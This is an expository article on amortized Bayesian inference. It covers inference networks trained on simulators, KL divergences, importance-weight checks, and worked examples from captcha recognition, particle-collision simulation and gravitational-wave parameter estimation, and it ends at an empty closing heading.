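# Amortized inference: compiling explicit reasoning into neural networks and checking the results

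## What amortized inference is and what it means to check it

Amortized inference answers many related questions about hidden causes by doing most of the computation once, in advance. In its usual modern form, a person writes a statistical model of how causes produce observable data, a computer generates many examples from that model, and a neural network trains on them until it can give a probability for each possible cause directly from new data. Training is slow, but each later answer takes a single pass through the network. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, trace the term to the practice of gradually writing off an initial cost. The parameter-estimating networks they survey take a few minutes to a few hours to train, then typically run at least a hundred times faster than classical methods. One of their examples is a NASA satellite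 that measures about a million light spectra a day, each of which needs its own carbon dioxide estimate.

The model that generated the training examples is still available after training. It is an explicit model, meaning a description that a person can read and a computer can execute or evaluate. It defines the correct answer even when that answer is impractical to compute directly, so it provides an exact standard for testing the network.

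### A fault and an alarm

Suppose a machine has a fault on 1 percent of days. An alarm sounds on 90 percent of days with a fault and 5 percent of days without one. These three numbers are a complete explicit model. The 1 percent is the prior, the probability of the cause before any data arrive. The 90 percent and 5 percent are values of the likelihood, the probability of the data given a particular cause.

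Now the alarm sounds. The probability of a fault in the light of that fact is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it in two steps. Multiplying prior by likelihood yields the joint probability of each cause together with the alarm:

fault and alarm: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

no fault and alarm: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

The two add up to 0.0585, the overall probability of an alarm, which statisticians call the evidence. Dividing by it gives

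P(fault | alarm) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

The figure is low because most days are healthy. Over 10,000 days, the expected counts are 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. On a day without an alarm, the probability of a fault is about 0.001.

A computer can run such a model forward, drawing at random whether there is a fault and then whether the alarm sounds. It can also evaluate the model, which means computing the joint probability of a given cause and given data. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) generally uses "model" to mean a stochastic simulator, a program that uses random numbers to produce values one could measure. Many scientific simulators are easy to run forward, but their likelihood is impractical to compute. Forward runs can be enough to train an inference network, which maps an observation to an answer or to a distribution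 over answers, but the strictest tests of its answers also require evaluating the model.

### Why exact inference becomes intractable

The evidence in the example is a sum of two terms, one per possible cause. With 20 components that may each be faulty or sound, the sum has 1,048,576 terms, and with 100 components it has about 10^30. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which each depends directly on only a few others. For some of these networks, algorithms can avoid computing most of the sum, but probably no algorithm can do this for all of them. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the relevant results. Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, because a Bayesian network can encode any Boolean satisfiability problem, a standard example of a problem with no known fast general solution. Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating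 the posterior to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

The same two researchers later found an important exception. They gave a randomized algorithm that is fast for networks in which changing a variable's direct causes never multiplies the probability of any of its values by too large a factor. In the alarm example, the largest such factor is 18 (0.9 against 0.05). If the sensor never gave a false alarm, the factor would be infinite. This kind of near-certainty makes it possible to encode a hard logical puzzle in a probabilistic model.

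Amortized inference avoids computing the sum. Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman (2016), in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, point out that running the program easily produces causes and data together, and that only inferring causes from data is hard. So one runs the program many times and keeps the pairs. A million simulated days would contain about 58,500 alarms, some 9,000 of them with a fault. For each pair, the network takes the data as input, outputs a probability for the cause, and is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the cause the simulator drew. On alarm days, the average penalty is smallest when the network gives a fault a probability of 9,000 / 58,500, which is the posterior. Training doesn't require computing the posterior, and the procedure is the same for 100 components as for one. Inference compilation applies this procedure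 to probabilistic programs in general.

The recipe sacrifices any guarantee of accuracy. The network learns most about the situations the simulator produces often, and its answers for situations between and beyond those are guesses, though they are sometimes very good.

### From the Helmholtz machine to amortized inference

The idea predates the term. In *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) described a network with two sets of connections. The "generative" connections run from the top layer of hidden units down to an image and model how images arise. The "recognition" connections run up from an image to a guess at the hidden unit values that could have produced it. The network fits its generative model to data by minimizing a quantity analogous to free energy in physics. They called this kind of network a Helmholtz machine, after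 Hermann von Helmholtz, who had held that perception relies on generative models.

The paper describes the exact posterior over hidden units as "exponentially expensive" to compute, so training alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, the recognition connections interpret real data, and the generative connections are adjusted to reconstruct it better. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce invented images, which the paper calls fantasies. The hidden causes of each fantasy are known because the network has just sampled them, so the recognition connections can learn to recover causes from data by training on these simulated pairs.

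Hinton and colleagues also identified two weaknesses that the method still has. First, the sleep phase trains the recognition connections on fantasies, which early in training differ greatly from the real data people want to use them on. Second, the recognition connections treat the hidden units within a layer as independent, so there are posteriors they cannot represent. For example, either a fault or a power surge might set off an alarm. Once it sounds, one of the two has probably happened but seldom both, and no pair of separate probabilities can represent that. The wake phase reduces this problem by changing the generative model until its posteriors come close to what the recognition connections can represent, and on a toy problem the remaining mismatch was only 0.08 bits. This works only when the generative model can be changed. If a person has written the model down and wants every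 number in it kept, only the recognition network can be adjusted.

Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) used the phrase "amortized inference" in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, a paper on Bayesian networks that proposed spending computation upfront to make a wide range of later queries quick. Gershman and Goodman (2014) brought the idea to cognitive science in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*. They observed that almost all standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice the computation. They suspected that people reuse earlier inferences, and tested this on 146 participants with a story about a hierarchy of officers, any of whom might defect and were more likely to if their superior had. Some participants answered a simple question before a harder one that contained it, and others answered the simple one afterwards. When the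 simple question came first, a participant's answer to it, put through Bayes' rule, predicted their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). In the reverse order it did not (−0.11). A second experiment found that participants were also faster when the simple question came first. The 0.28 correlation is modest, but the dependence on order is what we would expect if people reuse inferences.

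Later work uses the term more loosely. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) applies it to language models that answer correctly without reasoning at length. A footnote distinguishes this from the strict Bayesian usage, in which a network approximates an intractable posterior.

### Knowledge compilation, the exact counterpart

Knowledge compilation is an exact counterpart of amortized inference in logic. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) describes it as converting a theory offline into a form that lets a program answer certain questions quickly. The theory consists of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". The conversion may be very slow, but the time it takes is "amortized over all on-line queries".

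The alarm model shows how this works. Let F stand for a fault, D for the sensor responding to a fault, and N for a false trigger. The alarm sounds exactly when

(F and D) or (not F and N)

This formula is decomposable, meaning that no "and" joins parts that share a variable, and deterministic, meaning that no two branches of an "or" can be true at once. A program can therefore find the probability of an alarm in one pass, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or", which gives 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585. The left branch alone gives 0.009, and dividing this by 0.0585 gives the exact posterior. The pass takes time proportional to the size of the formula, even when a formula in this form has thousands of variables.

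The compiled structure may have to be very large. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that, unless a conjecture most complexity theorists firmly believe is false, no method can turn every formula into a reasonably small structure that allows fast answers to even one basic kind of question, whether a given clause follows from the theory. The result holds for any format of structure, including neural networks, so a network of manageable size cannot answer every such question about every theory exactly. Compilers for logic let some compiled forms grow enormous, whereas a neural network stays the same size but is not always exact.

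The compiled forms that support the most operations are often unsuitable for people to read, so neural networks are not the only opaque ones. An opaque compiled form can still be checked exactly. To check that a design matches its specification (a precise statement of what it must compute), one compiles both and tests whether every clause of each follows from the compiled form of the other. If all of them do, the design and the specification are equivalent on every input.

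### How far off the network is, and in which direction

With a neural network one has to measure a distance instead. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it depends on which distribution comes first. Write p for the true posterior, q for the network's distribution and z for a possible cause. Then

forward KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z) / q(z)]

reverse KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(z)]

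The forward version averages over causes that are probable under the explicit model, so it becomes very large when the network gives almost no probability to one of them. The reverse version averages over the causes the network proposes, so a cause it never proposes contributes nothing to the sum.

In the alarm example, p is 0.154. If a network outputs 0.25, the divergence is about 0.03 nats in either direction (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If it outputs 0.001, nearly ruling out the fault, the forward divergence is 0.63 nats and the reverse is 0.16. As the output falls towards zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse never exceeds 0.17.

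Training on simulated pairs minimises the forward divergence, averaged over the simulator's data. The forward divergence requires samples from the posterior. *Reliable amortized variational inference with physics-based latent distribution correction* (2022) explains that these are unavailable for any one observation, but that drawing a cause and its data together from the model gives such a sample with one simulation. The reverse divergence needs only draws from the network and a joint probability that can be evaluated, and many systems use it for that reason. In experiments on mixtures of bell curves, *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) found that forward training captured several separate peaks of a posterior, while reverse training tended to settle on a single one, even when the network could have represented more. However, when the network's family of distributions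 was too simple for the posterior, forward training produced a distribution that spread out to cover everything and greatly overstated the uncertainty.

Part of any such error comes from amortization itself. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) split the total error into two parts. Let q* be the best distribution that the network's output format allows for a particular input. The approximation gap is the reverse KL divergence from q* to the true posterior. The amortization gap is the further error in the network's actual output, which arises because one set of weights must serve all inputs. For a single yes-or-no fault, the format can express 0.154 exactly, so the whole error of a network that outputs 0.001 is amortization gap.

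Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, which learn a generative model of images and an inference network together. With a simple output format, the total gap on handwritten digits was 2.77 nats, split almost evenly between the two. On a harder set of small colour photographs it was 52.22 nats, of which amortization accounted for 37.47. Larger inference networks narrowed the amortization gap without closing it. To find q*, they ran a separate optimization for every image, which is the work amortization is meant to avoid. A user can still run that optimization for a single important input to remove its amortization gap.

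### Importance weights and sample efficiency

If the explicit model can evaluate joint probabilities, it can also correct the network. The network's distribution then serves as a proposal, a source of candidate causes. Each candidate z drawn for data x receives an importance weight:

w(z) = p(z, x) / q(z)

The numerator of each weight, p(z, x), comes from the explicit model, and the denominator, q, comes from the network. Candidates that the network proposes too often therefore get smaller weights than those it neglects. Over many draws, dividing by q cancels the frequency with which the network proposes each candidate, so the average weight approaches the sum of p(z, x) over all causes, which is the evidence. The share of the total weight on "fault" is its corrected posterior probability. This works even if the network is inaccurate, as long as it gives every possible cause a nonzero probability.

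Accuracy decides how many draws it takes. The standard gauge is sample efficiency, the effective number of samples after weighting divided by the number n drawn:

efficiency = (Σw)² / (n Σw²)

The efficiency equals 1 when all weights are equal. Suppose the network outputs 0.25 for a fault. A "fault" draw then has weight 0.009 / 0.25 = 0.036, and a "no fault" draw has weight 0.0495 / 0.75 = 0.066. The average weight is 0.0585, the average squared weight is 0.00359, and the efficiency is 0.0585² / 0.00359, or about 0.95. A thousand draws therefore give an estimate about as precise as 950 draws from the exact posterior would, and the reweighted answer is close to 0.154.

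Now suppose the network outputs 0.001. A "no fault" draw has weight 0.0495 and a "fault" draw has weight 9. The true efficiency, over an unlimited number of draws, is about 0.04. But a user with 1,000 draws expects to find one fault among them, and the measured result turns on how many there happen to be:

| "Fault" draws among 1,000 | Chance of this | Measured efficiency | Corrected probability of a fault |
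|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.04 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.267 |

If the sample contains no fault, all the weights are identical and the efficiency is perfect, but the corrected answer is worse than the network's original answer. Reducing the chance of such a sample to below 1 percent would take about 4,600 draws, and a user who does not already suspect a missing fault has no reason to take that many.

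The same thing happens at full scale. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) built a target distribution with eight separate peaks and a sampler that reproduced one of them exactly. The sampler's measured efficiency was about 0.99, even though it missed 87 percent of the probability. Networks trained in the ordinary way with the reverse divergence covered two of the eight peaks and scored between 0.91 and 0.97. Xu also proves that a sampler that is exact on part of the target and never samples the rest always scores 1, however small that part is.

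The average weight estimates only the covered share of the evidence, so in the unlucky 37 percent of cases it comes to 0.0495 instead of 0.0585. Noticing the shortfall requires knowing the true evidence, which nobody can compute in a hard problem. Xu proposes a separate search that runs an optimizer from many scattered points to find peaks of the explicit model's probability. The search uses the curvature at each peak to estimate how much probability lies under it, then compares this with how often the network's draws land nearby. On synthetic targets, this found the missing share to within a thousandth, using about 3 percent of the computation used for training. However, the search cannot prove that nothing is missing, because Xu shows that no finite number of evaluations can rule out a further peak.

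### Three kinds of check

The most familiar test of a probabilistic predictor is calibration, which checks, for example, whether an event happens in about 10 percent of the cases to which the predictor gives a 10 percent probability. Amortized networks are well suited to this test because, as *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) notes, the same trained network can be tested on any number of simulated cases without retraining. But calibration is an average over cases. A network that outputs 0.01 every day, whether or not the alarm sounds, is perfectly calibrated, because 1 percent of days have a fault. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a network can pass by merely repeating the prior, and that errors on different observations can cancel. An explicit model allows more demanding tests.

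A per-answer check tests one output against the explicit model at the time of use. The main example is importance weighting. This kind of check applies to the case the user cares about, and it can correct an answer as well as assess it. It loses some of the speed of amortized inference because every draw requires an evaluation of the model. A good result for one input doesn't test the next, and the check misses possibilities that the network never proposes.

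A whole-domain check is a proof that the network agrees with the specification on every input in a stated set. The alarm network has two possible inputs, so one can try both and compare the outputs with 0.154 and 0.001. Twenty yes-or-no sensors have about a million possible inputs, which a computer can still try one by one. Continuous inputs can't be listed, so formal verification has to prove statements about whole regions at once. Such a proof can come with a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check without anyone having to trust whoever produced it. A whole-domain check doesn't cover inputs outside the stated set or how the network reaches its answers.

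An internal check tests whether the steps inside the network correspond to the steps of an explicit algorithm. An alarm network might form the two joint probabilities and divide by their sum, or it might have stored the numbers 0.154 and 0.001. Both versions pass the whole-domain check, but they give different answers once someone adds the prior as an input and raises it to 0.02 for an older machine. In a well-known case, researchers looked inside networks trained to add numbers on a clock face. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) recounts that once such networks generalize, they come to represent the numbers internally as sines and cosines. Finding a sensible mechanism does not prove every output correct, because the mechanism may be imprecise, or something else may determine the output on inputs that the researchers did not try.

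None of the three checks tests the explicit model itself. Suppose the real false-alarm rate is 10 percent and the engineer wrote 5. The correct posterior is then 0.083, and a network that outputs 0.154 passes every comparison with the model while overstating the risk almost twofold. A wrong model can also cause the network to depart from the model's own posterior. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, contrasts networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard slow sampling method. MCMC run on a wrong model still targets that model's posterior, but a network whose real inputs look unlike its simulated training data can drift towards an answer that reflects its training set and architecture. Importance weights can reveal this drift because the network then disagrees with the model, but they cannot reveal the wrong false-alarm rate, on which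 the two agree. Finding that error requires comparing the model with the machine's log. The log shows alarms on nearly 11 percent of days, while the model predicts them on fewer than 6 percent.

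## Compiling probabilistic programs into networks, from captchas to particle collisions

The alarm model has a single hidden cause, but a program that simulates a circuit, an image or a particle collision makes many random choices. Their number can change from run to run, so a network with a fixed list of outputs can't represent them. *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2017) introduced inference compilation, a general way to train a network for such a program. The method covers "universal" languages, in which programs can loop and branch without restriction.

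### From a program to a network

A probabilistic program is ordinary code with two extra kinds of statement. A sample statement makes a random choice, and an observe statement ties a quantity in the program to data. Each complete run produces an execution trace, which lists the random choices in order. Each entry holds the value drawn, its address (the place in the code that made the choice) and the number of times the run has used that address so far.

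*Attention for Inference Compilation* (Harvey, Munk and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of a program that models a battery connected to a resistor that may be faulty. The program draws the battery's voltage from a bell curve centred on 5 volts, then samples whether the resistor is faulty. It then draws the resistance from a narrow bell curve if the resistor is sound, or from a broad flat distribution if it is faulty, and observes a noisy measurement of the current. Every trace has three entries, but the address of the third, the resistance, depends on whether the resistor is faulty.

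To produce training data, the compiler turns each observe statement into a sample statement, so the program samples the measurement as well as the hidden choices. The network takes the sampled measurement as input and goes through the trace in order. At each choice, it outputs a distribution and incurs the same logarithmic penalty as the alarm network. The compiler then discards the run and generates another, so the network can't overfit to a fixed training set.

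The network's core is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. At each step, it receives a summary of the data, the value of the previous choice and the address of the current one. A small output layer for that address turns the LSTM's output into a distribution suited to the choice, such as two probabilities for "faulty" or a curve for the resistance. The software adds a layer whenever training reaches a new address, so the network's structure follows the path the program takes.

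When real data arrive, the program runs again under the network's guidance. At each sample statement, the value comes from the network's distribution instead of the program's own, and the program continues from there. The completed run receives the importance weight

w = ∏ₙ g(yₙ) × ∏ₜ f(xₜ) / q(xₜ)

Here f(xₜ) is the probability the program assigns to choice t given the earlier choices, q(xₜ) is the probability with which the network proposed that choice, and g(yₙ) is the probability of the nth piece of data given the choices.

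Suppose the program makes 2 percent of resistors faulty and, given an odd current, the network proposes a fault with probability 0.8. A run with the fault gets a factor of 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025, and a run without it gets 0.98 / 0.2 = 4.9. If a sound resistor would almost never produce that current, g reduces the second run's weight to nearly zero despite its larger factor.

Ritchie and colleagues developed a related design, the guide program, which makes the same random choices as the model in the same order but takes their probabilities from neural networks. The user writes the guide into the model one sample statement at a time. In their first example, x is true with probability 0.75, and a measurement falls around 2 if x is true and around 0 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 1. For a measurement of 0.5, they set the guide's probability of "true" to 0.475 and describe this as the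 true posterior, but Bayes' rule gives 0.525 for "true" and 0.475 for "false". The error does little harm, because weighting the guide's samples restores 0.525 with a sample efficiency of 0.99.

Importance weights can't correct for a guide that never proposes a value the model allows. In *Synthesizing guide programs for sound, effective deep amortized inference*, Li, Ven and colleagues (2022) therefore generate the guide automatically from the model program instead of relying on the user to write a good one.

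### Captchas

A captcha is a distorted image of text that websites use to block bots. Le and colleagues wrote programs that generate captchas in seven styles. Each program randomly chooses the number of letters, then chooses the letters one at a time, renders them in the appropriate fonts, and adds distortion and noise. Given an image, the network outputs a probability for each possible number of letters, then a probability for each possible letter at each position.

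Each network had about 20 million parameters and trained on about 16 million synthetic captchas, which needed no manual labeling because each trace already contains the letters. On new images from the same programs, recognition rates ranged from 91.0 percent for the Facebook style to 99.9 percent for one of the two Baidu styles. Solving an image took less than 100 milliseconds, compared with half a second to eight seconds for published systems that cut the image into letters and classified each one. An earlier method that inverted a captcha program by MCMC took minutes per image because it started afresh each time.

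These rates measure how well the networks invert the programs. To test them on real captchas, Le and colleagues collected 500 images each from Wikipedia and Facebook, and at first the networks recognised fewer than 10 percent. The rates rose to 81 percent for Wikipedia and 42 percent for Facebook after the team adjusted the programs' priors for font size and noise several times. Both are far above the 1 percent at which researchers consider a captcha scheme broken. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, because the team appears to have adjusted the programs using the same images it reports results on.

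The early failure came from the explicit model, which didn't generate images enough like the real ones. Le and colleagues describe the danger as overfitting to the model, and advise making the program too broad rather than narrow and wrong. The networks also performed better on images the program hadn't generated when they proposed only the text and left the noise settings to be drawn from the program's own distributions.

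### Etalumis and the Sherpa simulator

Many sciences already have detailed simulators that would be impractical to rewrite in a probabilistic language. Sherpa, which simulates particle collisions such as those at the Large Hadron Collider, has nearly a million lines of C++ code. Lezcano Casado, Baydin and colleagues (2017) connected inference compilation to Sherpa in *Improvements to Inference Compilation for Probabilistic Programming in Large-Scale Scientific Simulators*. Baydin, Shao and colleagues (2019) scaled the method up on supercomputers in *Etalumis*. Their software intercepts Sherpa's requests for random numbers. During training it records the numbers, and during inference it supplies numbers that the network proposes, so the physics code needs almost no changes.

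The test problem was the decay of the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron. Sherpa generates a tau and the particles it decays into, and a simplified detector simulator converts these into energy deposits on a grid of 20 × 35 × 35 cells. The network has to infer from the grid what happened. The team found about 25,000 distinct random choices in Sherpa. In their largest training run, they trained a network with 172 million parameters on 15 million traces, using 1,024 supercomputer nodes.

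As a reference, the team ran MCMC, which repeatedly alters a trace, reruns the simulator and decides whether to keep the change. The MCMC results agreed closely with those of the guided runs for the variables the team plotted, including the tau's momentum and decay type. The MCMC run took 115 hours on one node, and the guided runs took 30 minutes on 24 nodes, a reported speedup of 230 times.

That figure compares elapsed time on different numbers of machines and leaves out training. Baydin, Heinrich and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in the Quest for Physics Beyond the Standard Model*, report guided runs of under 30 minutes on 20 nodes of the same type as the reference. Each guided run therefore used at most 10 node-hours, against 115 for the reference, which reduces computation at least elevenfold. Training the network took two days on 32 nodes, or about 1,500 node-hours.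 Guided runs would save that much computation after roughly 15 collisions, and the collider produces many millions of collisions per second.

The MCMC reference is also less precise than its length suggests, because its 7.7 million steps yielded fewer than 80 effectively independent samples, at about 100,000 steps each. That is enough to check the general shape of a distribution but too few to estimate the probability of a rare decay accurately. All the test collisions came from the simulator, so the agreement doesn't show how the method would perform on real detector data.

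Rare decays are also difficult for the network, because some are about 10,000 times less common than others and would hardly appear in training. Baydin and colleagues therefore trained on data in which every type of decay was equally common, and used the true frequencies when computing the weights. In one test, the simulated tau had decayed into a neutrino and three kaons, which is extremely rare, and the network proposed this decay as the most likely. Weighting moved most of the probability to a much more common decay, into a neutrino and a pion, which leaves similar deposits in the detector. Although the network's first choice was correct, the weighted answer was the better inference from the grid, and it matched MCMC.

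Another difficulty is that Sherpa often redraws numbers until they meet some condition, and such a loop can run for any length of time. The team drew the choices inside long loops from the simulator's own distributions. Naderiparizi, Scibior and colleagues (2022) explain in *Amortized Rejection Sampling in Universal Probabilistic Programming* that naive amortized inference in programs with such loops can produce estimates with infinite variance, which may converge too slowly to be useful even with more runs. They developed an estimator for these programs and proved that it has finite variance.

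### What a physicist can read in a trace

In Sherpa, an address is the chain of function calls that led to a random draw. The first three addresses in a tau trace correspond to the components of the particle's momentum. The fourth passes through `GenerateLifeTime`. The sixth passes through the `Select` function of a decay table and ends in a choice among 38 possible decays. A physicist can therefore read a trace as a history in which a tau with a certain momentum lived for a certain time and decayed in a certain way. The weighted traces give a set of alternative histories with their probabilities. In the kaon example, a physicist could separate the traces by type of decay and compare the momentum each type requires.

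Some entries are much easier to read than others. Sherpa draws almost everything as a number between 0 and 1, which is hard to interpret without the later code that converts it into a physical quantity. The team had to modify the decay choice by hand so that it appeared as one of several named categories.

A trace also doesn't show why the network proposed it. In the kaon example, the trace doesn't identify the grid cells that led the network to favour kaons or show that training had made kaons artificially common. The importance weight can be computed without this information, since it depends only on how probable the proposal was. But predicting which histories the network will miss requires studying the network itself.

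### Circuit faults and distant choices

One reason the network overlooks histories is that the LSTM can lose information about an early choice before the program reaches a later one that depends on it. Harvey and colleagues tested this with a program that draws x, then a series of irrelevant numbers, then y, and observes x² + y². The LSTM learned how y depends on x with 20 irrelevant numbers, but failed with 50. They then added attention, which stores a description of every earlier choice. At each new choice, the network gives each stored description a weight and takes the weighted average. This worked in both cases. In a version with 10 irrelevant numbers, two of the network's four sets of attention weights fell entirely on x. Such weights show which earlier choice the network used, but not what it computed from that choice.

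They also applied the method to a faulty electronic filter. The program gives each component a 2 percent chance of having a wrong value, and each possible short circuit or broken connection a 0.5 percent chance of occurring. An existing circuit simulator then computes the output voltage at 40 frequencies. An output of zero could come from a short across capacitor C2 or C4, but is unlikely to involve both. If a network proposed each short independently with probability one half, a quarter of its runs would contain neither short and a quarter both. A network that takes its earlier choices into account can propose exactly one short.

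On 100 simulated circuits, with 20 runs per estimate, the effective number of runs averaged 1.40 for a network that ignored earlier choices, 7.26 for the LSTM and 8.46 for attention without an LSTM. The average gain over the LSTM is modest, but attention can matter more in individual cases. For one circuit in Harvey and colleagues' 2019 preprint, 17 million runs without any network put the probability that inductor L1 or L5 was faulty at about 20 percent. The networks without attention gave these faults very little probability. The effective number of runs can fail to reveal this omission, so the 17 million unguided runs were needed to measure it.

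### Objects in a scene

Scenes with several objects raise a different problem, because the program can generate the objects in any order. Three objects can appear in a trace in six orders, all of which produce the same image. Le and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a network to count and locate clusters of points, and dealt with it by sorting the clusters by distance from the centre during training.

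In *Learning Object Representations Through Amortized Inference over Probabilistic Programs*, Silva, Oliveira and Pereira (2026) use inference compilation to train a network to invert a fixed program that generates scenes. The network has slots, separate blocks of numbers that can each represent one object. Many other systems learn the image generator together with the inference network, as the Helmholtz machine did. Silva and colleagues argue that a fixed program restricts what the network's internal representations can mean, which leaves fewer hypotheses to search and makes training more efficient. Their system was competitive with leading fully neural systems after several times fewer training steps. That comparison doesn't count the work of writing the scene program, which already specifies what an object is and how it appears in an image.

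## Black-hole mergers and the check against the exact likelihood

When two black holes spiral together and merge, they emit gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze the arms of a detector by far less than the width of an atom. Physicists can compute the wave that a given pair of black holes would produce and describe the detector's noise statistically. A computer can use this explicit model both to simulate detector data and to calculate how likely the observed data would be for a given pair. Astronomers can therefore train an inference network on simulated mergers and then check its answer for each real one, whereas the particle-collision tests used only simulated data.

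In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) carried out this check on 42 mergers. They call their network DINGO (Deep Inference for Gravitational-wave Observations) and its combination with importance weights DINGO-IS.

### From detector data to 15 numbers

Fifteen numbers describe a merger: the two masses, six numbers for the spins, the distance, two coordinates on the sky, the tilt of the orbit, the polarization angle, and the time and orbital phase of the merger. To make a training example, the computer draws these numbers from the prior, which allows masses between 10 and 120 times the Sun's. It then computes the wave with a waveform model, a fast approximation to the solution of Einstein's equations, and adds random noise with the same frequency spectrum as a real detector's noise.

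The likelihood uses the same ingredients. One subtracts from the data d the wave h that the parameters θ predict. If θ is right, only noise remains. For steady Gaussian noise with power S(f) at frequency f, the likelihood is

log p(d | θ) = −2Δf Σ |d(f) − h(f; θ)|² / S(f) + constant

where Δf is the spacing between frequencies and the sum runs over all frequencies and detectors. A poor match leaves a large remainder and so a low likelihood. Each evaluation needs a new waveform, which is the slow step.

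DINGO's network takes in eight seconds of data, or about 8,000 frequencies per detector, along with the current noise spectrum. An embedding network condenses this input, and a normalizing flow turns the result into a distribution over the parameters. In the version that *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (Kofler, Dax and colleagues, 2025) describes, the embedding network condenses the input to 128 numbers.

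A normalizing flow starts with a draw u from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and passes it through a chain of invertible transformations that depend on the data. The result is a proposed θ. Because every step is invertible, the program can also work backwards from θ to u and compute the exact density with which the flow proposes θ:

q(θ | d) = p(u) × |det ∂u/∂θ|

The second factor accounts for stretching. In one dimension, a flow that maps u to 30 + 2u doubles the width of the bell curve and halves its height. A chain of curved transformations can produce distributions that are bent or lopsided, or that have several peaks. Inferring a merger's properties requires this flexibility because, for example, a distant pair seen face-on can resemble a nearer pair seen from the side.

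More flexible generators exist, such as diffusion models, but *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* notes that evaluating their density takes more computation or is infeasible. Computing the importance weights requires dividing by that density.

DINGO often failed to learn one parameter, the orbital phase, and returned the prior instead. Phase is of little physical interest, but computing the likelihood requires it. Dax and colleagues therefore had the network infer the other 14 parameters and drew the phase from the exact likelihood, evaluated at 5,001 values. Changing the phase only recombines parts of a waveform that the computer has already calculated, so evaluating all 5,001 values takes barely more computation than evaluating one.

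### Forty-two mergers

Dax and colleagues first compared DINGO-IS with standard methods on two real events. For GW151012, the network's estimate of the chirp mass was noticeably off, with a divergence of 0.053 nats from a long MCMC run. The chirp mass is a combination of the two masses that largely sets how fast the wave's pitch rises. After weighting, the largest divergence for any parameter was 0.0022 nats, just above the 0.002 nats below which researchers treat two results as indistinguishable.

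The evidence, the overall probability of the data, was harder to judge. For the two events, DINGO-IS gave log evidences 0.09 and 0.15 lower than a standard sampler did, and the sampler's uncertainty was about 0.1. The differences could have been chance, but a network that misses part of the posterior also gives an evidence that is too low. To check, the team fitted a new flow to a million samples from the standard sampler for GW151012 and reweighted the flow's draws. This gave a log evidence of −16412.89, compared with −16412.88 from DINGO-IS. They describe the result as an indication, but not proof, that DINGO-IS was unbiased, because the two calculations are not fully independent.

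They then analyzed two catalogs, drawing 100,000 samples for each of the 42 events that fitted the mass prior. The median sample efficiency was 10.9 percent, or about 10,900 effective samples, with a fast waveform model, IMRPhenomXPHM, and 4.4 percent with a slower one, SEOBNRv4PHM. Inference with the slower model took about ten hours per event on 64 processor cores, mostly to compute waveforms for the check. A standard sampler would have needed several months. DINGO typically produces its unweighted answer, before the check, in under a minute.

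Efficiency is a strict measure because it responds to errors anywhere in the 15-dimensional distribution. For several events with low efficiency, the network's estimates of individual parameters still agreed well with the weighted ones.

### What low efficiency reveals

Most of the lowest scores had identifiable causes. GW200129 scored 0.1 and 0.4 percent with the two waveform models. Its data contain a glitch, a burst of noise from the instrument, and its orbital plane may wobble too strongly for either model to describe well. GW200322 scored 0.0 and 0.1 percent. It lies near the edge of the mass range used in training, and it may be a chance fluctuation in the noise rather than a merger. Several other low-scoring events also contained glitches.

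A low score can also depend on the waveform model. GW190701 scored 0.6 percent with the fast model and 10.1 percent with the slow one, on the same data. An astronomer can tell from a low score that the network and the likelihood disagree, but has to investigate further to find out why.

Dax and colleagues also tested DINGO on data that it should not be able to interpret. On a stretch with a glitch and no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001 percent. This is the lowest possible score with 100,000 draws, and it means that one draw has essentially all the weight.

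Next they tried adversarial inputs, data designed to mislead a network. Small changes to a real signal barely affected DINGO's output, which the team attributes to the noisy training data and a first layer that starts out tuned to the shapes of clean signals. So they began with pure noise instead and adjusted it over 400 steps until the network gave almost the same posterior as for GW150914, the first merger detected. The adjusted noise was visibly different from the real signal, and its efficiency was 0.006 percent, against 1.48 percent for the real data with the same network. The efficiency was so low because the black holes the network proposed didn't explain the adjusted noise, which the likelihood calculation revealed.

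As in the alarm example, the efficiency can look too good until a rare, heavily weighted draw appears. For GW200129, the efficiency kept falling towards zero as the number of draws grew. Dax and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the evidence estimate stabilizes with more draws.

### When the likelihood is wrong

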